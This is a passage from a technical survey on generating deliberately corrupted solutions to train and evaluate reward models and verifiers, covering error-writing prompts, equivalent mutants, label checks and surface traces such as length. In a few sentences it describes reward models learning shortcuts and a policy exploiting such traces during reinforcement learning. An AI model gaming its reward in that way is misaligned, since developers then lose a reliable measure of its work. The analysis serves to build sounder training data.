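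An ablation, which removes one part at a time, leaves the same question open. Removing the calculation verifier lowered performance by five points, the largest drop, as one would expect in mathematics. But removing the verifier for invented facts also lowered it, by two points. The paper's explanation is that a policy may justify a step with a formula that doesn't exist. Such errors seem rare in competition mathematics, however, so some of the loss may come from having five models instead of six.

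The verifiers were also tested on natural errors, using ChatGPT solutions that human annotators had labelled, 50 for each type of error. The specialised verifiers detected contradictions of the question and of earlier steps better than prompted ChatGPT or Claude did, but were slightly worse at detecting false and invented facts. ChatGPT did not write the training errors, so this is a fairer test than one using more errors planted by the model that did.

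In 2025, Rao and colleagues returned to training policies, using KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. With answers it had corrupted itself, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 47.2% to 56.5% on MATH, while with the original dataset's rejected answers it scored 46.8%. Those rejected answers came from other models, and each was picked at random from the three not chosen as best, so many may have contained no error. The experiment shows that definite errors work better as training data than doubtful ones. Unlike *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, it doesn't compare planted errors with the policy's own failures.

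The benefit also depended on the policy. Llama-3-8B-Instruct became worse at mathematics, falling from 28.0% to 25.8% on MATH and from 75.1% to 72.2% on GSM8K. Its largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, where its accuracy rose from 36.2% to 55.0%.

### Choosing the writer and the instructions

*Subtle Errors in Reasoning* argues for having the policy write the errors itself, because it should recognise where it is prone to make mistakes, but the paper doesn't compare the policy with other writers. The argument is plausible for style, since the policy's edits will read like its own writing. It is weaker for content, because altering a correct step on request is different from making a mistake by accident.

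Rao and colleagues used models of three sizes to write errors into the training answers for the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy's average over seven test scores was 66.4 with a 1.5-billion-parameter writer, 70.2 when it wrote its own errors, and 71.0 with a 72-billion-parameter writer. The small writer's disadvantage came mostly from TruthfulQA. On MATH, the policy scored highest with its own errors (56.5%) and slightly lower with the largest writer than with the smallest (55.0% against 55.6%). On GSM8K, it did clearly better with the largest writer. A stronger writer is thus a reasonable default for varied material, but the evidence doesn't show that mathematics needs one.

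Cost can decide which model to use when several write mistakes about equally well. *FG-PRM* compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet on 50 examples of each error type and found similar success rates. It used Llama because 12,000 examples from either of the others would have cost more than $400. Prices and models have changed since then, but a simple edit still may not benefit from the best available model.

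*Named or free error types.* Naming the error type gives control over the mix of errors, but it has made little difference to results in mathematics. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* also tried a prompt that asked for an error in the current step without naming a type, and told the model not to mention the error. The policy trained on those edits scored 59.7% on MATH, compared with 59.9% for the five named types. Rao and colleagues also found almost no difference, with 56.6% for unspecified errors and 56.5% for an equal mix of their three types.

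The results differ for other tasks. In Rao and colleagues' tests, training on errors of no specified type left the policy at 70.8% on GSM8K, slightly worse than before training, while a mix of logic and correctness errors raised it to 79.8%. Asking for invented material helped most with TruthfulQA. Specifying the type may therefore matter more when the model writing the errors would otherwise miss a weakness that the developer cares about. It also matters if the verifier has to name the error, as the six verifiers do.

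Rao and colleagues asked for mistakes at four levels of severity without specifying the type. On MATH, the policy did best with minor errors (57.3%) and worst with answers that were almost entirely wrong (53.3%). Averaged over all seven scores, the second most severe level was best. The clearest result is that the most severe level was worst on both measures. It left the average almost where it had been before training. Such obviously wrong answers would probably add little to a reward model's training either.

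*Subtle Errors in Reasoning* and *FG-PRM* end the corrupted solution at the wrong step. This suits a process reward model because the earlier steps are presumably correct, the last one is wrong, and nobody has to decide how to label what follows. But such a solution has no final answer. An outcome reward model needs a complete solution, and so does a developer who wants to check the label against an answer key.

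Asking the model to continue from the error produces the rest of the answer, but the model may add a second mistake or correct the first. Asking it to rewrite the whole answer adds another risk. If it also rephrases correct sentences, comparing the two versions no longer shows which difference is the error. This is a minor problem when the label covers the whole answer, but a serious one for labels on individual steps.

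Worked examples can clarify distinctions between types of mistake that definitions leave vague, such as contradicting the question versus contradicting an earlier step. The six-type system needs this precision and gives two examples each time. The other prompts for mathematics include none. However, the model writing the mistake may copy an example's pattern along with its idea.

Varying the wording of the instruction takes less work than writing examples, but it had no clear effect. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, ten model-written versions of the prompt for each type of mistake gave 59.3% on MATH, compared with 59.9% for the hand-written prompts. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on one lucky phrasing.

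### How prompted writers fail

A common failure is that the model labels its own mistake. A verifier trained on steps such as "20% of 180 = 46 (this is incorrect)" learns to look for the label. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials with model-written errors. Other teams evidently expected it, since four of the five prompts in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* tell the model not to state that it has made an error, and Rao and colleagues forbid explanations and notes. Subtler hints, such as explaining only the wrong step at length, are harder to exclude by instruction.

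Wu and colleagues also found that the models wrote implausible mistakes, and the other papers contain examples. When Rao and colleagues asked a model to add invented material to an answer about science in Descartes' time, it replaced atoms with tiny invisible fairies and called the idea "fairy theory". In *FG-PRM*, a step in a vector calculation cites the recent discovery of a "Chrono Vector" and adjusts the standard formula to account for the passage of time. The human reviewers counted this as a success because it was certainly a fabrication, but a policy trying to solve the problem is unlikely to write it.

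The prompts may encourage this. Rao and colleagues ask the writer to include the error clearly, and several of the *FG-PRM* prompts specify errors that are subtle but also clear enough to identify. The safest way for a writer to make an error clear is to make it absurd, but the most useful mistakes for a verifier are those that need checking.

The model can also fail in the opposite way, by writing a correct step. *FG-PRM* reports success rates from 88% to 100% for its six types of mistake, based on 50 examples of each, and prints some of the examples. One problem defines an operation a ∗ b = aᵇ + b and asks for (1 ∗ 2) ∗ 3. The model was supposed to contradict an earlier step, but it wrote that 3 ∗ 3 is 3³ + 3 = 30, which is the correct answer. The reviewers marked this as a failure.

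They also passed another step that is just as correct. The problem concerns a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 and asks for the distance between the centres of its inscribed and circumscribed circles. The writer was supposed to make the error of ignoring the user's instructions, but it correctly calculated the triangle's area as ½ × 5 × 12 = 30. The reference solution calculates the area a few lines later because the method requires it. A process reward model trained on this example learns to reject a useful step, so the 96% success rate for this type of error doesn't mean that 96% of the steps were wrong.

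A third example has an accurate step label but would mislead an outcome reward model. The task is to find the constant c for which f(−1) = 0, where f(x) = 4x⁷ + x⁵ + 3x² − 2x + c. The planted step misquotes the function, changing the powers 7 and 5 to 5 and 3. Every odd power of −1 is −1, so the terms keep their values and c is still 0. The writer followed its instructions, but anyone labelling the completed solution by its answer would have to mark it correct.

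Some of these failures may come from training, which rewards language models for being right. A correct next step is usually the most probable one, and the prompt has to override that tendency while keeping everything else natural. *FG-PRM* found that failures occurred mainly when a problem couldn't support the requested error, for example because it contained no real-world fact to contradict, or when the rules for an error type were too strict. Its feasibility check reduces the first kind of failure but doesn't eliminate it.

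Finally, a writer may keep repeating the same few mistakes. Asked many times to corrupt the pens solution, it might change 36 to another number nearly every time and never confuse boxes with pens. Developers can force some variety by fixing the number of examples of each type or by drawing a type at random for every step, but this doesn't balance the mistakes within a type. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* gives a rough idea of the effect of less variety. When one type dominated the planted errors, accuracy on MATH was between 58.6% and 59.0%, compared with 59.9% for a random mix. The differences are small for a test of this size, but all three narrow sets led to lower accuracy than the mixed one.

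Developers usually respond to these failures by adding more instructions and better examples. Wu and colleagues point out that tuning example prompts this way comes to resemble writing rules. A developer who wants carry errors in multiplication might find that the model produces absurd sums, add an example of a good carry error, then add others for digits in different places. By then the developer has described the error precisely enough to code it, and the code would be cheaper and more reliable than the prompt.

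That argument is strong for arithmetic, where someone can list the likely errors. It is weaker where the errors depend on the meaning of the problem, and Wu and colleagues accept that only prompting may scale in those cases. For example, a prompt can instruct a model to apply a theorem where one of its conditions fails, and the model can then look for a suitable theorem in whatever proof it receives.

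## Checking that the corrupted solution is really wrong

Rule-based corruption and prompting both sometimes leave a solution correct. Developers can catch many of these failures before training, but every check misses some. The right check depends on what the label means.

### What makes a label false

After an edit, it can be correct to label the changed step as wrong but incorrect to label the whole solution as wrong. The examples below come from the pens problem, where a solution counts as wrong if its final answer isn't 144.

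| What happened | Example | "The solution is wrong" | "The edited step is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit is equivalent to the original | "20% of 180 = 36" becomes "180 ÷ 5 = 36" | false | false |
| The edit touches nothing that matters | the heading "Solution" becomes "Working" | false | false |
| A wrong step leaves the answer right | 12 × 15 = 190, but the later lines still use 180 | false | true |
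| Two errors cancel | 12 × 15 = 190; 20% of 190 = 46; 190 − 46 = 144 | false | true, but the second error needs a label too |
| The original was already wrong | the original stops at 36, and the edit changes 180 to 190 | true, but the original's "correct" label is false | true, but the older error has no label |

Some developers instead call a solution wrong if it contains any bad step, so the label is accurate even when two errors cancel. Either definition works if the developer uses it consistently. But if a training set mixes natural errors, selected by their final answers, with planted errors that count as wrong because somebody planted them, two solutions with the same harmless slip can have opposite labels.

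Checking the original solution's final answer doesn't rule out errors in its steps. If the original is wrong, the corrupted version can be the better one. For example, if the original stops at 36 and the edit happens to add the missing line "180 − 36 = 144", the pair trains the reward model to prefer the wrong answer.

### Comparing answers and checking the algebra

The simplest check keeps a corrupted solution only if its final answer differs from the answer key. The prompt in *LEMMA* (2025), like the one from Shihab and colleagues, requires a wrong final answer. The model must act as a careless student and keep reasoning after the error until it reaches one.

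If the program that compares answers misses an equivalent form, such as 0.5 for 1/2, it confirms a false "incorrect" label. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows how common such labels can be among errors that models make naturally. The researchers examined 20 answers from a collection of supposedly incorrect ones by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that 8 were correct. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. To clean the data, they compared each answer with a set of acceptable answers, first with an algebra program and then with GPT-5. They also inspected samples by hand, added any mistakes by GPT-5 to its instructions as patterns to avoid, and ran it again.

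Comparing answers also discards wrong steps that still lead to the right answer, which a process reward model could have used. A judge model can have the same limitation by design. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) prompts its judge, Llama 3.1 405B, to ignore errors in the reasoning and consider only the final answer. That suits a study of whether models recover from perturbed reasoning, but it can't confirm that a step is labeled correctly.

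Symbolic algebra helps with both kinds of label. A program can confirm that 2(x + 1) equals 2x + 2 by subtracting one expression from the other and checking that the difference simplifies to zero. It can also reject the line 12 × 15 = 190, whatever the final answer. But it tests only whether an equation is true, and a true equation can be the wrong one to use. In the pens solution that ends at 150, both 12 − 2.4 = 9.6 and 10 × 15 = 150 are true, and the error is rounding 9.6 to 10 between them. Algebra programs are therefore more useful for catching the slips that rules produce than for catching misunderstandings.

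Checking is easiest when the corruption changes a single value and the right value is known. *When Tools Lie* (2026) tests whether language models notice a false result from a mathematical tool, such as a list of solutions with one missing. The researchers independently confirmed that each false result was wrong. Their evaluation has only 31 problems, but a training set with thousands of corrupted solutions needs an automatic check.

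### Equivalent mutants

Software engineers call accidentally correct corruptions equivalent mutants and have studied them for decades. In mutation testing, they measure the quality of a program's tests by making small changes to the program and counting how many of the changed versions, called mutants, fail a test. A mutant is equivalent if it behaves like the original on every input, so no test can detect it.

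No program can decide equivalence in every case. Suppose a program runs some other program Q and then returns 0, and the mutant returns 1 instead. If Q stops, the two return different values. If Q runs forever, neither returns anything, so they are equivalent. A checker that was always right about equivalence could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A few lines of arithmetic are still easy to compare because they always finish, but a checker for arbitrary programs must sometimes give no answer or a wrong one.

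Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates that 4% to 39% of all mutants are equivalent. They also tested how well different methods recognise equivalent mutants, using 3,302 Java pairs and 1,088 C pairs, each containing an original and a mutant. The scores below are macro-averaged F1. F1 combines the share of a method's detections that are correct with the share of cases it finds, and macro-averaging gives equivalent and non-equivalent mutants the same weight.

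| Method | Java | C |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "not equivalent" | 46% | 14% |
| Comparing the compiled programs | 51% | 10% |
| GPT-4, prompted without examples | 54% | 19% |
| GPT-4, prompted with three examples | 56% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 after training on the task | 82% | 89% |
| Best code model after training on the task | 87% | 92% |

The top row follows from the numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent mutants in the test sets. GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than the top row, which suggests that it called most mutants different from their originals. This bias is harmful in a filter for corrupted solutions because it lets accidentally correct ones through. The result is weak evidence about current models, because the GPT-4 version dates from 2023 and the prompt allowed only a yes or no, without letting the model reason through the code first.

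Training on the task made a large difference, even for UniXCoder, which has only 110 million parameters and was the best model for Java. But Shu and colleagues split the mutants into training and test sets at random, and all the Java mutants come from 19 programs. The trained models had therefore seen other mutants of the test programs, and would probably do worse on unfamiliar code.

Comparing compiled programs is more useful than its score suggests. If a compiler turns the original and the mutant into identical machine code, they must be equivalent, so a developer can safely discard the mutant. The method misses equivalent mutants that compile to different code, and Shu and colleagues also counted it as wrong whenever a program failed to compile.

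### Running the tests

A test that passed before an edit and fails after it confirms that the mutant is not equivalent to the original program. *SWE-Hub* uses this check, and so does *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which compares three bug generators on 15 Java projects. BugFarm, the generator introduced in that paper, prompts GPT-3.5-turbo to change the statements to which a code model gives the least attention. μBERT hides a piece of code and has a small language model fill the gap, and LEAM learned its edits from real bug fixes.

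| Generator | Mutants that compiled | Confirmed bugs | Confirmed in the maths library | Statements involved, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BugFarm | 35,359 | 86% | 96% | 3.2 |
| μBERT | 391,244 | 62% | 98% | 2.0 |
| LEAM | 272,972 | 59% | 98% | 2.7 |

BugFarm's large lead doesn't show that prompting beats hand-written rules, because neither of the other generators uses such rules. BugFarm also changes more statements at a time, which gives each mutant more chances to fail a test. The share of confirmed bugs evidently depends on the project too, since in the maths library nearly all the mutants from all three generators failed a test, and BugFarm had no lead. These percentages cover only mutants that compiled. Across all attempts, the three generators had a combined yield of 23%.

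Failing a reliable test is strong evidence that a corrupted solution is wrong, but passing is only weak evidence that it is correct, because the tests may never run the altered code with an input that exposes the bug. Ibrahimzada and colleagues sampled 300 of the 265,360 mutants that had passed every test and had three people label each one. By majority vote, 143 of the 300, nearly half, were real bugs.

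The automatic checks took about 60,000 processor-core hours for 1.9 million mutants. Human labeling took 290 hours of work, nearly an hour per mutant. Generating a BugFarm mutant cost only about $0.0004.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, apply the same idea to systems of several language-model agents that work together. They start from successful runs, have a model plant errors in the behaviour of chosen agents, and keep a corrupted run only if the whole system fails. They judge failure by comparing answers, running tests or asking a model, depending on the task. The share of attempts that caused a failure ranged from 34% to 77% across systems.

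A failed run shows that the planted errors together did harm, but not that each of them did. The runs that Kong and colleagues kept contain 2.6 planted errors on average, and the label lists them all. The labels still agreed well with the judgments of three experts, who classified the errors in 100 runs without seeing the labels. Agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 among the experts themselves. But keeping only failed runs discards useful examples for a process reward model, since an agent can make a real mistake that another agent later corrects.

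### A second model as judge

A model can judge corruptions that no program can test, such as a misread question or a theorem applied where it doesn't hold. How many failed corruptions it accepts depends on the model and the task. In *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers* (2024), GPT-4 turned 2,000 valid mathematics problems into supposedly unsolvable ones. Many were still solvable, so GPT-4 then judged its own work, and 635 problems passed. Only 363 of these (57%) were confirmed by both human annotators. The study corrupted problems instead of solutions, used an old model, and had the same model write and judge the corruptions. Its results are still a reason not to treat a model's approval as confirmation.

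Giving the judge a correct solution does not guarantee that it will find the error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tests models on locating the first mistake in a student's solution and finds that they fail, as its full title puts it, "even when allowed to peek into the solution". Because a reference solution may order its steps differently from the student's, the researchers also had a model rewrite the reference to match the student's solution as closely as possible. Developers who plant errors already have such a match, because the original differs from the corrupted copy only where the writer changed it. They can show the judge both versions, mark the difference and ask whether the new line is false. The judge may still call the line false just because it was changed.

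Human reviewers also make mistakes. Those in *FG-PRM* accepted a correct calculation of a triangle's area as an error. Because human review is slow, it is mainly useful for estimating what share of labels are still wrong after the automatic checks. Small samples can make that estimate misleading. A reviewer who finds no wrong labels among 100 examples can rule out a rate above about 3%, but not one of 1%.

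### How much noise is left

This example uses invented numbers to show how a check changes the training data. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 corrupted solutions and 8% of them are still correct. The checker catches 90% of the correct ones and mistakenly discards 3% of the wrong ones.

| | Still correct | Really wrong | Total | Share of bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 | 8% |
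| Discarded | 720 | 276 | 996 | – |
| Kept | 80 | 8,924 | 9,004 | 0.9% |

The share of bad labels depends heavily on how many corrupted solutions are still correct before checking. If 40% were, which is close to the highest estimate for equivalent mutants, the same checker would leave 400 bad labels among 6,220, or 6.4%.

Suppose the developer trains a verifier on the corrupted solutions and the 10,000 originals, which are all correct. If the verifier can't distinguish the originals from accidentally correct corruptions because they look alike, its loss is lowest when it predicts the share of these solutions labeled "correct". That share is 10,000 / 10,800 = 0.93 without the check and 10,000 / 10,080 = 0.99 with it.

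A prediction of 0.93 for every correct solution would do little harm, because it wouldn't change which solutions rank highest. But accidentally correct corruptions often share a feature, which lowers the prediction for correct solutions that have it. Suppose 400 of the 800 use the shortcut 0.8 × 180 = 144, while only 200 originals do. The best prediction for a correct solution with this shortcut is then 200 / 600 = 0.33, and the verifier will reject a valid method. If the check removes 90% of those 400 corruptions, the prediction rises to 200 / 240 = 0.83, which is still well below that for other correct solutions.

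Pairwise training has a related problem when both solutions in a pair are correct, because the edited one is still labelled as worse. If people labelled many such ties by guessing, about half of the labels would favour each solution, and the loss would be lowest when the scores were equal. Here the label always favours the original, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. The reward model can widen that gap only by learning to penalise harmless differences, such as the shortcut, an extra line or a slightly unusual phrase. An exact copy of the original has no effect on training, because the two scores are always equal.

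Rao and colleagues argue that DPO, which trains policies on pairs of answers, is especially sensitive to pairs in which both answers may be correct. DPO raised their policy's average score from 64.3 to 64.8 with the original dataset's doubtful rejected answers, and to 69.4 with rejected answers containing planted errors. But KTO, which doesn't use pairs, improved almost as much from the same change, from 65.7 to 70.2, so the results don't show that DPO is especially sensitive to such pairs.

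### What the filter throws away

A model used as a judge discards a wrong solution when it misses the error and labels the solution correct, so the good corruptions it removes are mostly hard negatives. This makes losing 276 good corruptions out of 9,200, as in the worked example, more serious than the number suggests. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that a needless discard by its own filter only makes the dataset smaller. That is reasonable when the discards are close to random, but not when they are concentrated among the hard negatives.

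Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 of the 9,200 wrong solutions contain an error that the judge usually misses. If the judge discards 250 of them and only 26 of the other 8,900, its overall rate of wrongful discards is still 3%, but it has removed 83% of these hard negatives and 0.3% of the rest. A verifier trained on the remaining solutions gets few examples of errors the judge misses, and this loss doesn't show up in the dataset's noise rate, which is still low.

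Using several judges changes the balance between noise and lost data. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) compares filters that rely on one classifier, on a majority vote or on agreement among all the classifiers, after deliberately mislabelling up to 40% of the examples in the classes most easily confused. The same choice arises with judge models. If three judges each had the error rates from the worked example and made their mistakes independently, the results would be:

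| When a corruption is discarded | Bad labels left | Good corruptions lost |
|---|---|---|
| One judge calls it correct | 80 | 276 |
| At least one of three calls it correct | 1 | 803 |
| At least two of three call it correct | 22 | 24 |
| All three call it correct | 217 | 0 |

The majority vote looks excellent only because the judges are assumed to make errors independently. Language models trained on similar data are likely to miss the same subtle errors. When all three judges miss a mistake, every one of these rules discards the solution that contains it.

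Tests can create a similar bias, since a bug that appears only with rare inputs is more likely to pass them and be discarded by a developer who keeps only confirmed bugs. Comparing final answers is safer in this respect because nobody has to find the error, so a subtle mistake that changes the answer to 150 is confirmed as easily as an obvious one. A prover has a similar advantage when the problem can be stated in formal logic. A judge model also becomes less biased if it has information that the verifier won't have, such as the original solution, the location of the edit and the correct answer. An error that is hard to find in a complete solution may be easy to confirm once its location is known.

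Developers can also inspect what the filter discards. In the worked example, 276 of the 996 discarded solutions really are wrong, and most of those are hard negatives. At the pace of the BugFarm labelling, reviewing all 996 would take about 960 hours of work. A random sample of 100 would take about 97 hours and contain around 28 real errors, enough to show what kinds of mistake the judge misses.

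## Removing surface traces and setting the difficulty

An accurately labelled corrupted solution can still be poor training data. If the wrong solutions are longer than the right ones, or more hesitant in tone, a reward model can learn to detect that difference instead of errors in the reasoning.

### How a reward model learns the trace

The pairwise loss falls as the correct solution's score rises relative to the wrong one's, whatever the reason for the difference. Suppose the wrong solution is the longer one in 90% of training pairs and the shorter one in 10%. A reward model whose scores depend only on which solution is longer minimizes its loss by scoring the shorter one higher by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, because σ(2.2) ≈ 0.9. It then ranks 90% of the pairs correctly, and its average loss is 0.33, down from 0.69 when the two scores are equal.

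The shortcut also slows further learning. The gradient's size is now 0.1 for the pairs ranked correctly and 0.9 for the rest. The average has fallen by almost two thirds, from 0.5 at the start to 0.18, which leaves a weaker signal for learning anything about correctness.

A test set made in the same way won't reveal the problem, because it contains the same trace. The policy's own mistakes may lack this trace, which leaves the reward model with little basis for detecting them. In reinforcement learning, the policy can also exploit the trace, in this case by writing shorter solutions.

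Rules tend to leave the contradictions and odd numbers described earlier, such as the unchanged 180 and the 37.4 returned pens. Prompted models change the length, tone, hedging and fluency of the text. If the original ends "180 − 36 = 144" and the corrupted version ends "so they would keep roughly 150 pens", the word "roughly" reveals which version is corrupted.

A 2023 result shows that success on simple errors can be misleading. In the test of FactCC's rule-made swaps described earlier, Laban and colleagues also tried general language models. The best, GPT-4, reached a balanced accuracy of 91%, below two near-perfect specialised detectors, SummaC and QAFactEval. SummaC, the top detector, caught every swapped date, name and number and every negated sentence, while the general models on average caught about half or fewer of each type. Laban and colleagues suspected that the specialised detectors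 had overfitted, but didn't test this directly. A third specialised detector reached only 67%, so specialisation alone didn't guarantee a high score. But on their harder benchmark of edited summaries, four general models overtook QAFactEval.

### Testing for traces

Before training a reward model, developers can check for traces by training a classifier to pick out the corrupted solution in each pair without the problem, then testing it on pairs from other problems. The classifier should be weak. If its only inputs are length, punctuation and word counts, with every number replaced by a placeholder, it can't check arithmetic, so an accuracy well above 50% points to traces. A strong classifier's accuracy on the full text is harder to interpret, because it could come from recognizing real errors such as 12 × 15 = 190, which is false whatever the problem is.

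In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on finished reward models, using solutions that policies had written. The reward models selected the best of several solutions when given the original problem, no problem, or a problem that belonged to another solution. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of the selected solutions on four mathematics benchmarks.

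| Reward model | No selection | Right problem | No problem | Another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B outcome reward model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B process reward model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the problem, each reward model kept between 70% and 80% of its gain, or slightly more. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly judge whether a solution is coherent. Judging coherence is partly legitimate, since a solution usually restates the numbers it uses and a reader can check much of the working from those. The Llama models also used the problem when they had it, since they did worse than no selection when shown the wrong one. The risk is that a reward model gives a high score to a coherent solution to a different question, such as one that correctly finds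 how many pens customers return.

Length alone can reveal many hallucinated answers, and checking it takes only a few lines of code. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers to questions about financial filings. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, while half of the faithful ones had 25 or fewer. Labeling every answer under 28 words faithful and the rest hallucinated would therefore be right at least 75% of the time.

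A length gap doesn't always come from the corruption method. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that a model's natural errors also tend to be longer than its correct answers, and that length alone often detected errors as well as elaborate methods did. A useful baseline is the length gap between the policy's own right and wrong solutions. If planted errors add 40 words and natural ones add 5, the corruption method accounts for most of the 40-word gap.

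Developers can also test a finished detector separately on short and long texts. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this with four length bands. It reports AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong text as more suspect than a random correct one. Its detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in every band, so the detector can't have relied mainly on length.

Likelihood is a rough measure of fluency, usually reported as perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted errors with prompted models and measured a perplexity of 12.14 for the corrupted English texts and 11.05 for the originals, and 16.74 and 16.67 for the Chinese ones. They took this as a sign that the edits left no visibly unnatural artefacts. The English difference is small, but two averages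 can be close even if the corrupted version is less likely in nearly every pair, so developers should also count how often it is. A false fact is also unlikely in itself, so a fairer comparison leaves out the edited words.

Summary figures don't replace reading the data. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a setting, meant for judges' one-letter replies, that also cut off model-written wrong answers after five tokens. One judge then picked the right answer in only 64% of Turkish pairs, compared with 96% of English ones. The gap survived an increase from 50 examples to 500 and disappeared when Ballı corrected the setting. Only reading the answers had exposed the fault, and Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 from each writer before calculating anything. Rules make such faults easier to catch. When Ballı deliberately skipped 20 of 50 rule-based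 edits, comparing each text with its original found all 20. (This finds missing edits, not harmless ones.)

*Harmless rewrites.* Once the reward model is trained, developers can ask the model that wrote the errors to rewrite correct solutions without adding one. The reward model should score these rewrites about the same as the originals. Here is an example with invented average scores:

| Solution | Average score |
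|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 |
| Harmless rewrite | 0.5 |
| Corrupted version by the same writer | 0.0 |

The reward model scores original solutions 2.0 points higher than corrupted ones, which corresponds to a probability of σ(2.0) = 0.88 that the original is better. But 1.5 points of that gap appear even when the rewritten solution is still correct, so they are a penalty for the writer's style. The error itself accounts for only 0.5 points, and σ(0.5) is 0.62. On the policy's unedited solutions, the reward model's performance will probably be closer to 0.62.

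Existing reward models react to harmless changes. In experiments by Shihab and colleagues, padding and reordering changed process reward models' scores, and *reWordBench* (2025) shows that reward models get worse when their inputs are reworded without changing the meaning. The benchmark uses 28 transformations, including paraphrase and translation into another language and back. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes that some of them, such as turning text into speech and back, may not fully preserve the meaning. If the meaning changes, a lower score is partly deserved, so developers need to check that their rewrites are still correct.

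There is no agreed threshold for alarm. With 1,000 test pairs, 55% accuracy from a weak classifier indicates a real but minor trace, while 80% indicates one large enough to explain most of a reward model's apparent success. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) flags any detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of a baseline that only compares wording. That baseline reached 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular benchmark whose wrong answers were written by ChatGPT. The baseline uses the reference answer, which a reward model doesn't see, so 0.98 overstates what a reward model could exploit. The comparison is still sound, because a detector deserves credit only for what it adds to a method that can't judge correctness. The clearest warning is a harmless rewrite that lowers the reward model's score nearly as much as a real error does.

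### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to remove surface traces is to pass the correct solution through the same rewriting model, with the same prompt apart from the request for an error. Both solutions then have that model's length and tone. This roughly doubles the amount of rewriting, and the model may introduce a mistake into the correct solution, so that version needs checking too. It also moves both solutions away from the policy's style, so the reward model is never trained on the kind of text it will have to score. Including some of the policy's own right and wrong solutions would help with the style mismatch.

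Small edits leave fewer surface traces. If only one number differs, the original and edited solutions have almost the same length and tone. But small edits also limit the variety of mistakes, because a misunderstanding of the problem usually changes several lines.

Small edits also cause a problem when developers use the pairs to train a policy by DPO. The two solutions are identical up to the edit, so the log-probability of that shared text cancels out of the gap between them, and nothing in the basic loss keeps the text probable. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the correct solution by 2 and that of the wrong one by 5. The gap widens by 3, so the loss falls, but the policy becomes e² ≈ 7 times less likely to write the correct solution. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* added a loss term to counter this problem.

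Mixing writers makes it harder for a reward model to rely on one model's habits. Qiu and colleagues used three writers from different model families and kept a text only if all three rated it highly. The developer has to run and check several models. Mixing also fails if all the wrong solutions come from the writers and all the correct ones from the policy, because the reward model can still learn to tell the policy's solutions from the others. The developer can check whether the mix has worked by leaving one writer out of training and testing the reward model on that writer's errors.

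Even a detector trained on a mixed set may not work well on other data. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 5,000 examples at a time, the models improved on the benchmark's own test set but got worse on outside collections of English text and agent tasks. They suspect the decline came from differences in error types and context, so it may not be due to surface traces.

Matching pairs on length means discarding those that differ by more than, say, 10%. In the financial dataset, this would remove at least half the pairs, since half the faithful answers have 25 words or fewer and every hallucinated one has at least 28. Matching is also most likely to discard mistakes that need a long justification. A less wasteful option is to balance the pairs so that the wrong solution is longer in about half of them, but this works only if the writer produces enough short errors. If the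 policy's natural errors are longer, both options also remove a real clue. That loss may be acceptable, because a policy can learn to write shorter mistakes.

### Setting and measuring difficulty

Once length and tone no longer reveal the errors, the developer can choose how hard the errors are to find. One way is to describe the difficulty in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues did this for HaluText, the part of their benchmark that covers factual text, mostly encyclopedia passages and answers to questions. They then measured how often 14 language models detected the errors, counting a reply of "uncertain" as half.

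| Tier | What the prompt requests | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | unrelated names, large errors in numbers or dates | 87.5% |
| Moderate | similar names of the same kind, believable alternatives | 76.7% |
| Subtle | closely related names, small shifts in numbers or dates, invented details | 81.6% |

The "subtle" errors were easier to detect than the "moderate" ones. A likely reason is that the tier doesn't control how many errors a passage contains, and a model needs to notice only one error to reject the passage. For encyclopedia passages, the program separately chose to change 10%, 25% or 60% of the names and numbers, and for some subtle passages a second prompt added false details to text that already had errors. One subtle example has five altered facts and an invented magazine citation, while an obvious one has three altered facts. Developers should set the number of errors and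 their subtlety separately, and measure the difficulty of each tier before relying on its name.

Errors made by a rule can be graded by size, but a small error isn't always subtle. Changing the answer in 12 × 15 = 180 to 181 is a smaller edit than changing it to 190, yet 181 is easier to reject because a multiple of 15 can't end in 1.

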